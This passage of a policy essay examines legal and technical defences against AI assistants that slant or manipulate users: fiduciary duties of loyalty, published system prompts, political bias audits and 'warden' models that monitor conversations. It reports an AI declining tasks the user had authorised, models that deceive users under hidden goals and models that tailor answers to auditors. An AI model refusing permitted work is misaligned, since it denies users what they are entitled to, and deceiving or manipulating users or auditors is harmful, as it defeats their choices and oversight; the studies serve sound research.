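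This would make covert operations more expensive without stopping them. A careful operator can pay through a front company or avoid using local staff. But treaties and compute limits would do little about such an operator either, and most of the covert operations that OpenAI exposed reached few people. Conduct rules look more useful against lenders, parties and companies that regulators can identify, find and penalize.

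### The risk to dissent

China's rules show how easily protection from manipulation can become part of political control. The article that forbids chatbots to exploit users' emotions also forbids them to incite subversion, spread rumours, promote "historical nihilism" or violate "socialist core values". Providers must prevent all of these to stay in business, and they can use the same content filters to do it. The Soviet government similarly used the 1936 radio convention to support its case against Western stations.

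Democracies could misuse such powers too. Under the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, so a governing party's supporters could report every opposition chatbot during a campaign. Even if the authority dismissed every complaint, a small party might stop using its chatbot because it couldn't afford lawyers.

The requirement of significant harm is the best safeguard against this. A court can look for harm in a bank statement or a medical record without deciding which opinions are acceptable. If legislators removed the requirement so that Article 5 covered the housing bot, an official would have to judge whether 30 true claims and seven false ones had distorted a citizen's political thinking. The gap in Article 5 therefore results largely from keeping officials out of political arguments.

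Requiring disclosure seems safer because nobody has to decide what is true, but it can expose people. A dissident who uses AI to write leaflets in better English may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A law could require only campaigns that spend more than a set amount to name their sponsors. That would exempt her, but it would also exempt a foreign operation that split its budget among enough small front groups.

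## Duties on suppliers and defences for the people targeted

A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business has broken the law even if the investment does well. The conflict of interest is itself the wrong, so nobody has to prove a loss. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulation only if it has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it usually doesn't cover a supplier that slants its assistant's answers. If the main danger comes from suppliers, it makes sense to ask whether the law should treat them more like trustees, lawyers and doctors.

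### A duty of loyalty

In law, a fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of their own, because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgement and can't easily check it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that suppliers of AI assistants are in the same position, because suppliers decide how the assistant behaves, users can't see the training or the tests, and people rely on an assistant more the longer they use it. In Lange's view, this would apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and told about their life.

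Suppose a company that builds data centers also runs an assistant, and a regular user asks it about a local ballot measure to restrict them. The company has told the assistant to emphasise jobs and leave out water use. Every sentence in the answer is true, and the user suffers no injury. A duty of loyalty would still forbid the answer, because the company let its own interest shape the advice. Nobody would have to show that the answer changed a vote. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies this reasoning to shopping, where a platform might secretly instruct its AI to favour certain sellers even when they charge more.

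The duty would also affect how suppliers train their models. Lange has no objection to training on signals that track whether users benefited. Satisfaction ratings are less reliable, so relying on them at first raises only a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the supplier knows that the ratings are misleading and keeps using them because correcting them would reduce engagement. Training a model to keep people talking for the sake of revenue is a conflict of interest from the start. The supplier would have to remove the conflict or neutralise it, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the answers. If neither worked, it would have to stop training the model this way. By this standard, the flattering update to GPT-4o looks more like carelessness than disloyalty, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

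A slant that comes from the training data and serves no one's interest would not breach the duty of loyalty. Lange would cover it with a separate duty of care, which obliges suppliers to look for gradual harms that users can't notice. Lange concedes that this duty also gives suppliers more power, because they have to watch their users more closely.

A North Carolina General Assembly bill, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would give suppliers a legal duty of loyalty to users. Suppliers could not design chatbots that influence users "to achieve particular results that are against the best interests" of those users. The attorney general could sue, and so could anyone who suffered an injury, for at least $1,000 per violation. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) had already criticised an earlier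 North Carolina bill with a duty of loyalty as too sweeping.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty. Users seldom find out that an assistant has steered them, and each usually loses too little to make suing worthwhile. The three Stanford researchers want Congress to impose the duty and want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, to collect reports of serious incidents. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require providers to register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

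But Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only when an AI acts on someone's behalf, such as by booking a hotel, so it would not cover the answer about the ballot measure. They would begin with health care and finance. Their narrower duty is easier to enforce than a general one, because a court can compare the hotel the agent booked with a cheaper one it could have booked.

Suppliers could also accept the duty by contract. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted it. The terms mostly leave the risk of relying on an answer with the user. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers could not otherwise trust them with confidential material. The large AI companies' refusal is therefore a business decision and does not prove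 that the duty is unworkable.

It is sometimes unclear who would owe the duty, because one company may train a model, another host it and a third build the product. *AI Agents are not ready* considers this division of control a basic obstacle to treating AI agents as fiduciaries. Lange answers that each company owes the duty for what it controls. That works for the largest assistants, where one company usually controls almost everything. Lange leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for an open-weight model that people run themselves.

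### When users want something that is bad for them

Loyalty to a person can mean doing what they ask or doing what is good for them. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, discusses a user who asks which vape is best. A loyal assistant could mention the health risks and then answer, as a sensible adviser would, but it should refuse to help with self-harm. Erickson suggests considering how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it affects other people. These considerations still leave many hard cases.

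An assistant that applies its duties too strictly can also become unhelpful. Greenwood gave an older OpenAI model a contract that listed its duties and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of the responses. In one kind of failure, the model declined tasks the user had authorised because it wrongly treated its authority as uncertain.

The problem is harder in politics. A conservative may want an assistant that argues like a conservative. A court should not decide whether that is good for her, but North Carolina's phrase "best interests" could lead it to do so. A narrower duty would forbid suppliers from using the assistant to pursue their own aims, while letting users choose theirs. Grok could then argue a conservative case for someone who wanted one, but xAI could not secretly move everyone's answers to the right.

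Erickson also proposes that assistants disclose their conflicts of interest. Grok, for example, could remind people who ask about Elon Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral about its owner. This would be easy and honest, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative they can use.

### Publishing the instructions

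A duty of loyalty is easier to enforce if outsiders can read the supplier's instructions to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chat products, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Published prompts can still be incomplete. Simon Willison found that Anthropic's left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

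European regulators can see more than the public. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a description of how their most capable models should behave, including the system prompt. The code doesn't specify which prompt, and a company may use a different one in each product. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the code must mean all of them. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but the prompt for outside developers did not.

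Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies that want more than the standard documents can ask the seller for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The rules also forbid developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The rules cover only what the government buys, so they do not directly benefit voters at home.

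Congress could extend disclosure to everyone. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to publish their specifications but does not want the government to "dictate where AI companies set the ideological dial". Under this approach, no official has to decide what a fair answer is, which is the hardest question about bias.

Companies may fight such a law in court. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak and to reveal trade secrets. By July 2026 the case had reached a federal appeals court (Open Markets Institute, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the law instead of suing. Sokhansanj expects companies to use xAI's arguments against later transparency laws.

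Publishing the instructions would have revealed the order to leave out water use, but outsiders can find a slant that comes from post-training only by testing the answers.

### Audits without an agreed centre

Before Sweden's election in autumn 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, from opinion pieces to social media posts, and compared them with the parties' positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and that GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts. Only Grok stood out, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

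Other audits have produced different results. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used a Danish election questionnaire and placed every chatbot at the centre or to its left. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT mostly presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini usually gave both sides. The countries, tasks and models differed, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but a supplier could choose whichever audit suited it.

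The audits also define neutrality differently. One definition is the middle of a country's politics, which varies by country and election. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* asks whether a model with a perfectly central score would be neutral or biased towards centrism. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead tests whether a model responds to opposing political views with equal depth and quality. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 and about as well as Grok 4, though Anthropic was evaluating its own model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses editorial rules written by senior experts, with a different standard for each type of question, and gives a verdict of only "approximate neutrality".

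Even with an agreed definition, an auditor may not see the answers that users see. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models adjust their answers to who seems to be asking, so test results partly reflect who the tester appears to be. The most common questionnaire is also lopsided, since someone who mildly agreed with everything would score slightly to the right. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a model's neutrality also shifts with the language of the question.

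Researchers at Princeton got closer to ordinary use by having 160 American ChatGPT users ask election questions in their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms. Each person asked with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and with it switched off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but an auditor using a new account, with no past conversations, would have missed it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

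These problems make it unwise to fine a company for failing to be neutral, but they matter less if the auditor looks for changes in an assistant's answers. The New York Times showed that Grok's answers had moved right by comparing them under old and new instructions, and it did not have to decide where the political centre was. A regulator could require large suppliers to let auditors ask an assistant the same questions before and after each update, and to explain any large shift in the answers. This would catch an owner who decided to use the assistant politically, though not a slant that had been there from the start.

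The choice of auditors also matters, because a government that can punish suppliers for bias can pressure them to favour the government. The American purchasing rules carry out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", a title that suggests officials were worried about bias in one direction. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Several independent auditors with the same access would be harder to capture than one official body.

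### Making it easier to leave

Competition gives users some protection if they can leave an assistant they no longer trust. Someone who has used one for two years may hesitate to switch, because a rival would start with no information about them. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law, would give people a copy of their chats in a format other software can read. It would also forbid suppliers from using chats to target advertising, which would remove one reason for suppliers to keep people talking.

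Competition law can also stop a company from using its assistant to promote its other products. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars designated large platforms from favouring their own services. They want a similar rule for AI agents, whose users often can't see which options the agent rejected.

None of this guarantees better answers, since competition can also reward flattery. Competition policy works better against an owner who wants to push one political line on everyone, which is harder when no assistant has most of the audience.

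### Freedom of thought

Some lawyers would start from the rights of the person being influenced. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought. Governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but they may never restrict what people think, even in an emergency. The article also forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to hold the beliefs they choose.

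An absolute right has to be narrow, because no justification can excuse violating it. If every slanted answer violated it, sermons and advertisements would too. Coercion is also a poor description of most AI persuasion. People choose to talk to an assistant, can close the window, and mostly change their minds because it gives them reasons.

But people who choose to have a conversation don't agree to everything that happens in it. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a ballot measure has not agreed to a hidden campaign, just as a patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to take part in an experiment. A lonely person whose AI companion threatens to disappear may not feel free to leave. The right could plausibly cover the most extreme cases, in which the influence is hidden or the person can hardly resist it, but it is too blunt for less serious cases, such as an answer that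 leaves out water use.

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, proposes a broader right to "cognitive liberty" in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including mental privacy and freedom of thought. She is mainly concerned with devices that read or alter brain activity. But people also tell assistants things they would tell nobody else, so a right to mental privacy could limit what suppliers do with that information.

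Human-rights treaties bind governments, not companies. They would apply most directly to a government that ordered a supplier to slant its AI's answers. A country would still have to pass an ordinary law to protect people from the supplier itself, such as one imposing a duty of loyalty.

### A second AI that watches the conversation

Laws take years and do little against foreign operators. People might protect themselves sooner with a second AI that reads their conversations and warns them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 participants. Each had four conversations with an AI, about which candidate to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. The AI helped honestly in two of the conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as getting the participant to hire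 the weaker candidate or choose a fund with a high broker fee.

Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the exchange after each of the AI's messages. It could send the participant a private warning but could not block anything. Participants made the decision the manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The reduction was largest for investments (45 percentage points) and smallest for hiring (19 points, which could have been due to chance).

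Wardens also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. This matters a great deal if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1,000 people each have one such conversation and 10 are manipulative. At these rates, the warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and cause about 85. If all decisions count equally, it would do more good than harm only when at least a fifth of the conversations were manipulative. Some false alarms did little harm, since people who refused to share a folder usually offered particular files instead. Even so, a warden makes more sense for a conversation with an unknown seller than for every chat with an assistant.

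The hiring result is also discouraging for politics. An AI can promote the weaker candidate for a job by stressing some true facts over others, much as a slanted assistant would with candidates for office. The warden was worst at catching this, and it often flagged honest discussions of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. A warden that reads only one person's chats also can't detect that thousands of other people are getting the same slant.

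If the same company supplies someone's assistant and their guardian AI, or warden, it could make the warden overlook the company's own slant. In the experiment with people, Google had made both the manipulator and the warden. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might also be more suspicious of some values or groups than others, and it has to read everything the user writes.

Their computer simulations suggest a partial solution. Across 14 scenarios in which AI models played the users, manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, was one of the two wardens that best balanced protection against false alarms. People could run such a warden on their own computer, choose one from a different company and keep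 their chats private. But the simulated users did not closely match how people behaved, so the small warden still needs to be tested with real participants.

### Warnings before the conversation

A cheaper defence is to teach people about manipulative tactics in advance. A short video might show how false deadlines work, to help viewers recognise one later. In the simulations, telling the AI "users" to be cautious and look out for manipulation protected them nearly as well as some wardens did. This is weak evidence about people, because they forget instructions and get tired.

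Warnings have had mixed results in studies with people. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their views. But when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the chatbot's effect fell by about half. A warning about the specific conversation seems to help more than a general one.

Lessons on manipulative tactics would also miss much of what makes AI persuasive. People can learn to notice appeals to fear or guilt, but the most persuasive models mainly supplied large numbers of factual claims. Teaching people to distrust chatbots that give many facts would lead them to reject a good deal of accurate information. Labels on AI-made images have already made people more sceptical of true claims. Any trial of advance warnings should therefore measure whether people get better at telling true claims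 from false ones, not only whether they believe fewer false ones.

### Public bodies that look for foreign operations

No individual can see that 5,000 accounts belong to one intelligence service, so some countries have given a public body the job of finding such operations. France set up VIGINUM in 2021 to detect foreign interference online, and Sweden opened a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. In 2024 VIGINUM exposed the network of pro-Russian websites now known as Pravda.

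Such a body has an advantage over a fact-checker because it can ask who is behind a campaign without ruling on whether the campaign is right. Someone who opposes aid to Ukraine can still want to know that the Russian state wrote the post they were about to share. But the body needs to be independent of the government of the day, or it may be tempted to call a domestic protest foreign.

A detection body would also have to look beyond social media. It can read public posts, but it can't read people's private chats with AI assistants and shouldn't be able to. It could instead ask the main assistants about the stories a foreign network is spreading, and tell the suppliers when those stories turn up in the answers. NPR's reporters did much the same, and an agency could do it every week in every language the country's citizens speak.
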